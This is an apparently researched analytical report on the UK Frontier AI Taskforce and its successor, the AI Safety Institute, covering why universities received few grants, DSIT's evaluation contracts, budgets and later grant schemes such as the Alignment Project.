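In April the UK government presented the Taskforce mainly as a way to build up British capability in foundation models, which did not obviously call for an in-house laboratory. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that by the time he took over in June, the Prime Minister's mandate was to build a research team rapidly. It is unclear who changed the plan in those two months, or whether anyone considered a grant programme and rejected it.

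### The summit deadline

Hogarth had less than five months between his appointment and the end of the Bletchley summit. If time was the main obstacle, one would expect DSIT to have made quick purchases before November and started on grants soon afterwards.

The evidence supports the first half of that prediction well. In September Hogarth reminded peers that the summit was seven weeks away, and said he had learned from building start-ups that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing." UKRI took about eleven months to set up its AI research hubs. A department with an experienced grants team might have run a small grant competition in a few months, but the Taskforce was still hiring its first researchers. Even if it had awarded grants by October, the winners could hardly have produced results in time for the demonstrations at Bletchley.

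Despite the deadline, the Taskforce could have opened a competition in September and chosen the winners in the new year. DSIT also kept buying in the same way after the summit. Nine of the thirteen known contracts began in January or February 2024, and there is no sign of an open competition for any of them. Ministers didn't announce the Institute's first grants until the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, more than six months after Bletchley (Computer Weekly, *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*).

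Camrose's evidence in November also suggests that most of the money was for after the summit. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that he thought the Institute had about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total. DSIT said in the Institute's founding paper that annual funding would continue at the 2024–25 level. If both statements were accurate, about £65 million of the original £100 million was for 2024–25, leaving about £35 million for the year of the summit. His total supports this reading, because six years at £65 million is £390 million.

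DSIT could answer that it faced another deadline after the Bletchley summit. In December Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the next set of models would come out within six months, and by February the Institute had begun testing models before their release. Officials also need time to design a grant scheme, so they may have started on the one announced in May soon after the summit. That would make the summit a good explanation for the lack of grants in 2023 and a partial one for the following winter.

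### Confidential models and security clearance

Some of the Taskforce's work was too sensitive for an ordinary university project. DSIT argued in the founding paper that "only governments" could run evaluations related to national security, because the tests required very sensitive knowledge. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, for instance, requires knowing which information would be useful to an attacker. Three of the seven people on the Taskforce's first advisory board held national security posts, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

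Access to the models was a separate obstacle. The AI companies had promised it to the Taskforce, but no known promise covered universities. The Taskforce may have had no right to share that access with academics it gave grants to, although it could bring them onto its own team. This may be why Yarin Gal became its research director while keeping his post at Oxford, but nobody seems to have given that as the reason.

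Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, chaired a group for DSIT that fed project ideas to the Taskforce. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that the group produced none for defence because such ideas were hard to get from the defence community. An open call for grant proposals might have run into the same difficulty.

American organisations held nine of the thirteen known contracts. Two Californian non-profits, FutureHouse and Rethink Priorities, were among them. Several of the nine contracts were for tests in cybersecurity and biology, the two areas that most worried the security agencies. If secrecy was the main reason universities received so little in grants, one would expect DSIT to have bought sensitive work only from cleared British organisations or from large contractors used to handling secrets. Some of the American suppliers' staff may have held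 American clearances, and DSIT may have kept the most sensitive parts of the work for itself. But if it could divide up the work for a small non-profit in San Francisco, it could presumably have done the same for a British university.

Some British academics were also involved in security work. Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, told the same hearing that her institute was MI5's "first public partner". Muffy Calder, a computer scientist and vice-principal at the University of Glasgow, told the committee in October that she had a role in national security.

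Much safety research didn't need secret knowledge or a company's permission. Ben Brooks of Stability AI told peers in September that an open language model funded by the government of Abu Dhabi rivalled one of the models behind ChatGPT and was available to anyone. Academics could have used such a model to study why safeguards fail or how a model represents information internally. They couldn't have used it to find out what the newest closed models could do, which was the Taskforce's most urgent question. Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation for keeping certain evaluations inside government, but a poor one for funding no university research.

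### Too few university groups

Another possibility is that universities had little of what the Taskforce wanted to buy. It needed people who could test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, and very few people did that work in 2023.

Ministers and officials often described expertise in frontier AI as scarce and concentrated in industry. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that, by some accounts, the people who truly understood the area would fit into "one train carriage". She was defending the appointment of experts with conflicts of interest, so she had a reason to stress how rare they were. Sam Cannicott, a DSIT official, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the evaluation of frontier models "really only sits in the hands of industry". DSIT's founding paper said that work on evaluations was becoming more common in academia, but that only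 a few private organisations were testing the most advanced systems.

Academics disputed part of this. On 17 October, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the Southampton computer scientist Wendy Hall rejected the criticism that nobody in British academia had been looking at large language models, saying that a number of British experts were researching them. Hall had sat on the AI Council, a group of outside advisers that the government disbanded that year, and said it had written to a minister about these models before ChatGPT made them famous. Lawrence, another former member, said he had been advising the government for seven years, so he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth talked about its lack of expertise.

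Both sides could be right, because a professor can be an expert on language models without ever having tested whether one could help with a cyberattack. Hall's evidence shows that Britain had academics who could have moved into the field, but it doesn't show that many were already working in it.

Computing power was a real constraint. Calder told the Communications and Digital Committee that universities were good places for a lot of AI research, but that some work on language models needed "massive compute power". She said nobody had yet worked out how to make that available to academics. The Frontier AI Taskforce also complained of a "compute divide" between industry and researchers in universities and the public sector. Isambard-AI was supposed to narrow the gap, but academics had to wait until 2025 for the full machine. They could have used grants to rent chips in the meantime.

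A shortage of groups is a better reason for not hiring universities than for not funding them, because the government can use grants to create a capability that barely exists. The Royal Statistical Society made a similar argument in *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023), published two days before the Taskforce's first progress report. It asked the government to urgently fund a Centre for AI Evaluation.

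Without open competitions, DSIT also had little chance of finding out what universities could offer. The Frontier AI Taskforce asked any organisation that could "step up and join these teams" to get in touch, but there is no known record of who replied, or of any university that tried to join and failed.

Personal networks may have mattered as much as ability. In its September report, the Taskforce announced Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety as partners and said that its team included people with experience at these organisations. Officials in a hurry would naturally turn to people their new colleagues knew and trusted. This is an inference from the names, and neither partnership is known to have involved a payment. The Taskforce also had links with Oxford and Cambridge, through Gal and David Krueger. But those links may have been less useful for winning money, because paying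 the research group of someone who was helping to run the programme would have created a conflict of interest.

### UKRI's existing programmes

UKRI was already funding a lot of AI research in universities. In October 2023, Camrose listed £117 million for doctoral centres and £80 million for research hubs, which together came to almost twice the Taskforce's budget. In *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*, UKRI also announced a consortium led by Professor Gopal Ramchurn that would fund multidisciplinary research on responsible and trustworthy AI.

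Ministers could reasonably have decided that universities already had a funder and that the Taskforce should do something else. DSIT's founding paper comes close to saying so. It promised that the Institute would avoid duplication and concentrate on work that universities and companies could not do or were not doing. It also named Responsible AI UK, a research programme, among the projects that the Institute's evaluations of harm to society would build on. Hall and Calder both praised UKRI's funding, so the idea that universities were well served was not merely convenient for the government.

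But that sentence in the founding paper doesn't settle who should do the neglected research. If academics weren't working on a question because they lacked the money, the Institute could have paid them to start. The same paper said the Institute would "conduct and support" promising lines of research that other organisations were neglecting. Because it dates from November 2023, the paper is also better evidence of plans for the Institute than of the Taskforce's reasons that summer.

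Lawrence's account suggests that there was too little coordination for a deliberate division of labour. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that he was "utterly confused" by how little attention existing university programmes had received when the government announced its new plans. The government was promoting an AI safety summit while putting £30 million into a responsible AI hub, and he saw little sign that it had connected the two. He blamed this on a new department that was still getting established.

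UKRI's programmes may also have been a poor substitute. Lawrence said that in the early days of machine learning he found it very difficult to get money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (now part of UKRI) because its system worked best for established communities. He said European funding kept him in academia. Frontier model evaluation was at least as new in 2023 as machine learning had been then, so it may have faced the same disadvantage.

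In 2024 the Institute started its own scheme, *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, because it wanted more research on the systems and infrastructure around AI models. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that UKRI was already funding enough university research. UKRI's funding probably made it easier for ministers to leave universities out of the Taskforce's plans, but no known statement from 2023 gives this as the reason.

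Both bodies answered to DSIT at the time, so one department could have planned their work together. Joint planning may become harder if they are separated. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that the Institute was to move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and UKRI to a new business and science department.

### What critics and supporters wanted

People who discussed the Taskforce in 2023 disagreed about its priorities, but few of them argued about university grants.

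Innes gave the clearest defence of a new approach. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that most of the leading work was happening in companies, so "we cannot do what we have always done to tackle it". Companies' budgets for staff and chips meant that government needed to make a "step change", she said. Her support is notable because she was about to run a research institute that might have hoped for some of the money, although she also had good reason to stay on friendly terms with ministers.

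Harding worried that Hogarth was building a team from a single discipline. She noted that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth pointed to the security officials and the family doctor on the board, and asked for patience.

Lawrence supported the Taskforce but doubted that a central team was enough. He said organisations can absorb a new technology by putting experts next to the people who do the everyday work, as Amazon did when he worked there, or by gathering them in a separate group. A separate group picks up deep expertise faster but struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation. He also thought that £100 million was getting too much attention, given that UKRI's budget was about £7 billion a year. He thought it mattered more how government used the research it already paid for.

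Brooks, whose company released open models, wanted public money to reach the independent developers and small firms that built on them. He said France had put €40 million into open-source development and €500 million into wider work on language models since the Taskforce began.

Hall told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Taskforce had become "very narrow". She had originally supported its funding because she hoped it would look at whether Britain should build its own language model. But when the chair asked whether it needed a broader agenda, she said that would be "the wrong thing to do" and called instead for a new independent council to advise on AI as a whole. When discussing the role of the Turing Institute, she also said she firmly believed that "research happens in universities".

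The Institute faced similar complaints the following February. Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities* (2024) quoted a call for it to work with statisticians and data scientists, and for government not to rely solely on major technology companies. Working with them could have meant advice or secondments as easily as grants. In the same month Hogarth wrote that he wanted the Institute to be a hub for "galvanising safety work in companies and academia", but he didn't say whether it would pay for any of it.

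None of these critics asked DSIT to give universities part of the Taskforce's £100 million as grants. The Royal Statistical Society probably came closest with its proposed evaluation centre. Universities may have asked for grants in private, but the public criticism gave ministers little reason to reconsider. The academics with the best access to Parliament mostly wanted the government to listen to them and use the research it was already funding.

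## What the AI Safety Institute kept and what it changed

In November 2023, the government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade. DSIT said in the Institute's founding paper that this depended on the Institute continuing to show that it needed "that level of public funds".

The Institute has kept a budget of roughly the promised size, an in-house research team and the practice of buying research from companies and non-profits. Its main change was to start giving grants. Universities led 17 of the 20 projects in its first scheme, worth up to £3.4 million. They probably spent most of that after March 2025, when the original £100 million was due to run out.

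### The budget and staff since April 2025

In evidence to peers, Camrose put the yearly amount at about £65 million. The founding paper said the money would come from the government's research and development budget, which also pays for UKRI's grants.

Searches found no figure for 2025–26, the first year after the £100 million. In March 2026 a peer asked what ministers were doing to strengthen the Institute's capacity and resources. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, described its international agreements but gave no budget or staff number.

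According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for the Institute in her June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets several years ahead. Highways Magazine reported that the review's £2 billion for AI covers April 2026 to March 2030. If the Institute's money covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year, slightly below Camrose's figure even before adjusting for inflation.

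The second announcement came in October 2026 from a new Chancellor, John Healey. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the Institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. This was part of a package worth more than £700 million, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). The Treasury didn't say which years the £120 million was for.

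| Period | Institute's budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | About £65 million | Camrose's evidence in November 2023 |
| 2025–26 | About £65 million | Assumes that ministers kept the promise |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | About £60 million a year | Assumes that the £240 million covers four years |
| Same four years, with the new money | About £90 million a year on average | Assumes that the £120 million is on top and also lasts until March 2030 |

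Ministers seem to have more or less kept the promise, and may now be going well beyond it. No known document explains how the Institute met the condition. The Spending Review may have been the test, since departments have to justify their bids to the Treasury.

The research team has grown a lot. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) said the Institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Using the same deliberately high estimate of £171,000 per person as for the Taskforce's researchers, 100 people would cost £17 million a year, or 28% of a £60 million budget. On Camrose's figures, the share in the team's first year was roughly a tenth. On these assumptions, more than two-thirds of the budget still goes on something other than technical staff, and there is no public breakdown of that spending.

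The Institute's spending may soon be harder to trace, because Andy Burnham's new government decided in July 2026 to disband DSIT and the spending will appear in a different set of accounts. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

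### What DSIT went on buying

DSIT awarded four later contracts for the Institute between October 2024 and July 2025. They are worth up to £10.6 million, and none went to a university.

| Supplier | Work | Dates | Value (£) | How DSIT chose the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter Society | Administering a fund for evaluations | 21 Oct 2024–31 Mar 2025 | 2,300,000 | From a list of approved suppliers; competition unclear |
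| Faculty | Mapping how attackers could get round safeguards | 11 Nov 2024–31 Mar 2025 | 298,630 | From a list of approved suppliers; competition unclear |
| Frontier Economics | Research and analysis on request | 13 Jan 2025–13 Jan 2027 | 3,000,000 | Two-stage competition |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on cyberattacks and AI autonomy | From 1 July 2025 | Up to 5,000,000 | Competition with 18 bids |

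DSIT held a competition for the largest of these, initially worth £2.5 million with the option to double. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025; AISI is the Institute), 18 organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized, whereas Faculty's summit contract had drawn a single bid.

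On the form, DSIT again classified the purchase as outside the procurement regulations, but this time it explained that it had used an existing purchasing system for AI. The system is a list of approved suppliers that departments can invite to compete, so a university could have bid only if it had joined the list. DSIT didn't name the 17 losing bidders, so it is unclear whether any were universities.

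The £3 million contract with Frontier Economics, a consultancy, also followed a competition. DSIT screened suppliers and then invited some of them to bid (DSIT, 2025). It wanted work "at pace" from a supplier "who has built up the domain knowledge" about the Institute. The second phrase could mean a firm that already knew the Institute, which would favour past suppliers, or one that would learn about it over the two years.

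The other two awards are harder to classify because their listed procedure covers both small competitions and direct purchases. The dates suggest at least some comparison of bids. For Faculty, DSIT (2024) gave a closing date in mid-September, an award a month later and a start in November, whereas the September 2023 contract had the same closing, award and start date. Faculty's new contract also cost much less, at about £15,000 a week against about £58,000 a week before the summit, though DSIT may have needed fewer people for a less urgent job.

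Smarter Society is the most interesting of the four for universities because it was hired to run a fund. The Institute wanted outsiders to write many more tests of dangerous capabilities. DSIT (2025) describes the contract as being for administering the fund, but £2.3 million is a lot for five months of administration by a small company, so most of it was probably meant for the people who wrote the tests. Some of them may have worked at universities, but DSIT named no recipients. It published the contract notice only in October 2025, six months after the contract had ended.

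The Smarter Society and Faculty contracts, and the first eleven weeks of the Frontier Economics contract, fall within the period the £100 million covered. Including them raises the known spending on outside research up to March 2025 from £3.9 million to about £6.8 million.

### The first grants

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers announced a scheme worth up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", meaning the effects of AI on the institutions, infrastructure and people that use it. Computer Weekly reported that the partners were UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute. Applicants had to be in the UK but could work with foreign colleagues. According to the AI Safety Institute, their host organisation could be a university, a business, a civil society group or part of government.

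The first phase offered up to £200,000 for 12 months. The later call, AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, named two parts of UKRI as partners: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, which funds business research. It didn't mention the Turing, which later won one of the grants.

There were more than 300 applications. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes how over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the Institute picked the final 20. The two UKRI bodies led the process, so the Institute didn't have to build its own grants office. Unlike in an ordinary UKRI grant round, the Institute made the final choice.

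Of the 20 winners, 17 have a university listed first. They come from 13 universities, with three projects at Oxford and two each at Edinburgh and King's College London. The other three are the Alan Turing Institute, a health technology company called Newton's Tree, and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator.

At the maximum of £200,000 each, the 17 grants come to £3.4 million. British universities probably kept a little less than that, because some projects have other partners. King's, for example, is working with two companies, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics, and one of the Oxford projects includes McGill University in Canada.

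The subjects are very different from what DSIT was buying from its contractors. A Nottingham researcher is studying how to investigate AI accidents and learn from them, a Coventry team is looking at the risks of training driverless cars on artificial data, and a group at Queen Mary is working on AI in the workplace. One Oxford project, on AI agents that operate a computer, does include evaluations and is perhaps the closest to the Institute's own work. Hardly any of this research would need secret knowledge or special access to a company's model.

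It is unclear what happened to the other half of the £8.5 million. Ministers had said the best projects could get further funding, and AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) still had an entry on a second phase. Searches found no second-phase awards.

### Whether the first grants came from the £100 million

If DSIT paid for these grants out of the second year of the £100 million, universities did get grants from the Taskforce's original money, but late and through its successor.

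Ministers announced the scheme in 2024–25. Mian told MPs that the £100 million was the Institute's money for that year and the year before. Any grant money the Institute paid out before the end of March 2025 therefore came from the £100 million, unless UKRI contributed.

But very little can have been paid out by then. Computer Weekly reported that applications closed on 26 November 2024 and that the Institute planned to award the money formally in February 2025. The projects had 12 months to run. Since costs count in the year the work is done, even projects that started on 1 February would have had only two months in 2024–25, which would put about £0.6 million of the universities' £3.4 million in that year. If the projects started in April, the figure would be zero.

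One could also count the money when DSIT promised it, as with the contracts. If DSIT signed all the agreements by the end of March, the full £3.4 million would then count towards the second year. Adding the generous estimate of £2.6 million for the period up to March 2024 would bring the universities' total to £6 million, or 6% of the £100 million.

No known document shows which year's budget DSIT used, but the grants probably came mostly from the 2025–26 budget, because most of the work happened that year. Either way, the Institute did give universities something while the £100 million lasted, because it designed a grant scheme for which they could apply and had probably chosen the winners by the end of the period. But the announced £8.5 million does not count as money that universities received from the Taskforce.

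### The Challenge Fund

The UK government launched a second scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025. It was for research on security threats from AI, such as misuse and attacks on safeguards, so it was closer to the Institute's main work than the systemic grants were.

Under the rules in AISI's *Grants*, universities and non-profits in the UK or abroad could apply for £50,000 to £200,000. The Institute named no funding partners. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. If it passed, one of the Institute's researchers helped them develop the full proposal. The published timetable allowed eight to ten weeks from application to decision, compared with about nine months between the announcement of the systemic grants and their planned award date.

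The Institute originally planned to pay when a project finished, which would have left the host to cover all the costs until then. Three months in, it announced that it would pay monthly in arrears, mainly to help smaller organisations. It also published guidance on eligible costs, because applicants had found the budgeting confusing. By then it had received more than a hundred applications.

The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to DSIT (2025). Searches found no list of winners, so the number and value of awards to universities are unknown. The £5 million would pay for 25 grants of the maximum size or 100 of the minimum size. When DSIT last edited its notice, that October, it still listed the fund as a closed opportunity rather than an award, but officials may not have updated the status. The notice also gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end date, which must be an error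 for a research programme.

### The Alignment Project

The third and largest scheme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on how to get AI systems to do what people intend and remain under human control. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million from funders including the Institute, UKRI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (another British public funder), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. A good part of the scheme's money came from outside the British government.

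Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. The programme could also offer computing credits.

This was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this work, had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

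The first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says that the Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then new partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government, had helped to raise the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, so the Institute now tests the models of a company that helps to pay for its grants. There is no sign that this has affected its tests, but the Taskforce had no comparable arrangement on record.

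The Institute's announcement links to the full list of winners but doesn't say how many were universities. Most of the winners that the Institute and the universities describe are American. Economists at Yale and MIT are using the theory of incentives to study how to control AI systems, and a Stanford project aims to make the results of training more predictable. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's management science and engineering department, lists two more projects. A fifth award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and is also one of the Alignment Project's advisers. The winners come from eight countries, so British universities' share could be quite small even if academics won most of the money.

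In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer, but it doesn't seem to have happened. By August the project's website, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said that applications were closed. It also said, without giving a reason, that the Institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

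| | Systemic safety grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total | Up to £8.5 million | £5 million | Over £15 million, later £27 million |
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000–£200,000 | £50,000–£1 million |
| Who could apply | UK researchers with a host organisation | Universities and non-profits, UK or abroad | Almost any research team worldwide |
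| Awards | 20 | No list found | 60 |
| Led by universities | 17, worth up to £3.4 million | Unknown | At least 4, probably many more |
| Latest position | No second phase found | Closed August 2025 | Closed, second round apparently dropped |

### How much the grants amount to

A £200,000 grant is small next to the Institute's contracts. Faculty's two-month contract before the Bletchley summit was worth £487,325, almost two and a half times as much. Per month, Faculty received about fifteen times as much as a university team with a full grant. The grant might pay for two postdoctoral researchers for a year, with some left for overheads. Faculty's price would have included staff at short notice and presumably a profit.

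Together, though, the grants are substantial. The 20 systemic grants could cost up to £4 million, slightly more than the thirteen known evaluator contracts from 2023 and early 2024 combined. If the Institute spent the whole Challenge Fund and provided all of the first £15 million for the Alignment Project, its three schemes would come to £24 million. That would be about 13% of the roughly £190 million it had between April 2024 and March 2027, based on the budget figures above. The true share is probably lower because other funders provided some of the £15 million, but nobody has published the Institute's own contribution.

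Even so, the Institute now seems to give at least as much in grants as DSIT spends on its known research contracts, the reverse of the Taskforce's approach. The change is smaller for British universities. Only the 17 grants from the first scheme can definitely be traced to them, and these are worth less than 2% of the £190 million.

### Whether the Taskforce set a precedent

The Institute may have made similar choices to the Taskforce because it was following precedent or because it had the same job. These explanations are hard to separate, since the Institute inherited the Taskforce's people along with its work. If it kept a practice after the original reason for it had gone, that would suggest it was following precedent rather than responding to circumstances.

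The budget is the best evidence that precedent shaped the Institute. Ministers carried over the Taskforce's funding before anyone knew what the Institute would need. A year and a half later, under a different government, the Spending Review seems to have set almost the same figure. Officials probably started from the existing budget, as they usually do, though the Treasury may have worked out the figure afresh.

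The decision to keep an in-house research team is much easier to explain by need. DSIT argued that outsiders couldn't verify the companies' own tests and that only governments could test for threats to national security. Both arguments would have applied even if the Taskforce had never existed. AI companies have also kept releasing new models, so a government that wants to test them before release needs a permanent staff. Still, the Taskforce made it easier to choose an in-house team again, because the team and the companies' promises of access were already in place by November 2023.

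After the summit, DSIT started to hold competitions for contracts, but some of the same suppliers kept winning. The change suggests that haste was a major reason for the direct awards of 2023, though not the only one, as DSIT was still making them in early 2024. Rethink Priorities had two small contracts in early 2024, at least one of them awarded without competition, and its British arm then beat 17 other bidders to one worth up to £5 million. It may well have had the best bid, but it had also spent three months learning, at public expense, what kind of tests the Institute wanted, a chance no university had been given.

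Precedent explains the grants least well. If the Institute had simply followed the Taskforce, it would have continued without grants, but ministers announced the first scheme only six months after the Institute opened. The systemic grants and most of the alignment projects described above also fit the idea that the funding route depended on the type of work, since academics got money for questions they could study openly, while the Institute and its contractors ran the confidential tests.

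The first scheme's timetable supports the view that the Taskforce had too little time to award grants. The scheme took about nine months from announcement to planned award, even with UKRI's help. If Hogarth had announced an identical one on the day of his appointment, the money would have gone out in March 2024, long after the summit. The Challenge Fund's timetable is evidence against this view, since its ten weeks would have fitted between his appointment and the summit. But the fund relied on the Institute's own researchers to help applicants with their proposals, and in the summer of 2023 there was hardly anyone to do that.

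Beaumont (2025), writing as the Institute's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, said that its programmes to support outside research had attracted "thousands of proposals". That makes it harder to argue that there would have been nobody to fund. It doesn't prove that British universities could have done the Taskforce's evaluations, because interest in AI safety grew quickly after 2023 and many of the applicants were abroad or worked on something other than dangerous capabilities.

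The grants still resemble the contracts in giving the Institute influence over the research. It made the final choice in the first scheme and offered its own researchers to help shape proposals in the other two. That is more influence than UKRI normally has, though less than a customer has over a supplier. The Institute may have kept the habit from the Taskforce's time, or any funder with a hundred specialists of its own may be likely to work this way.

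The choices other countries made about similar institutes aren't independent evidence for the explanation based on need, because many of those countries already knew of the British example. Baroness Lloyd told peers that similar bodies had appeared around the world "in UK AISI's image". A better test would be whether governments with no Taskforce and no knowledge of the British example set up similar institutes and spent their money in the same way.
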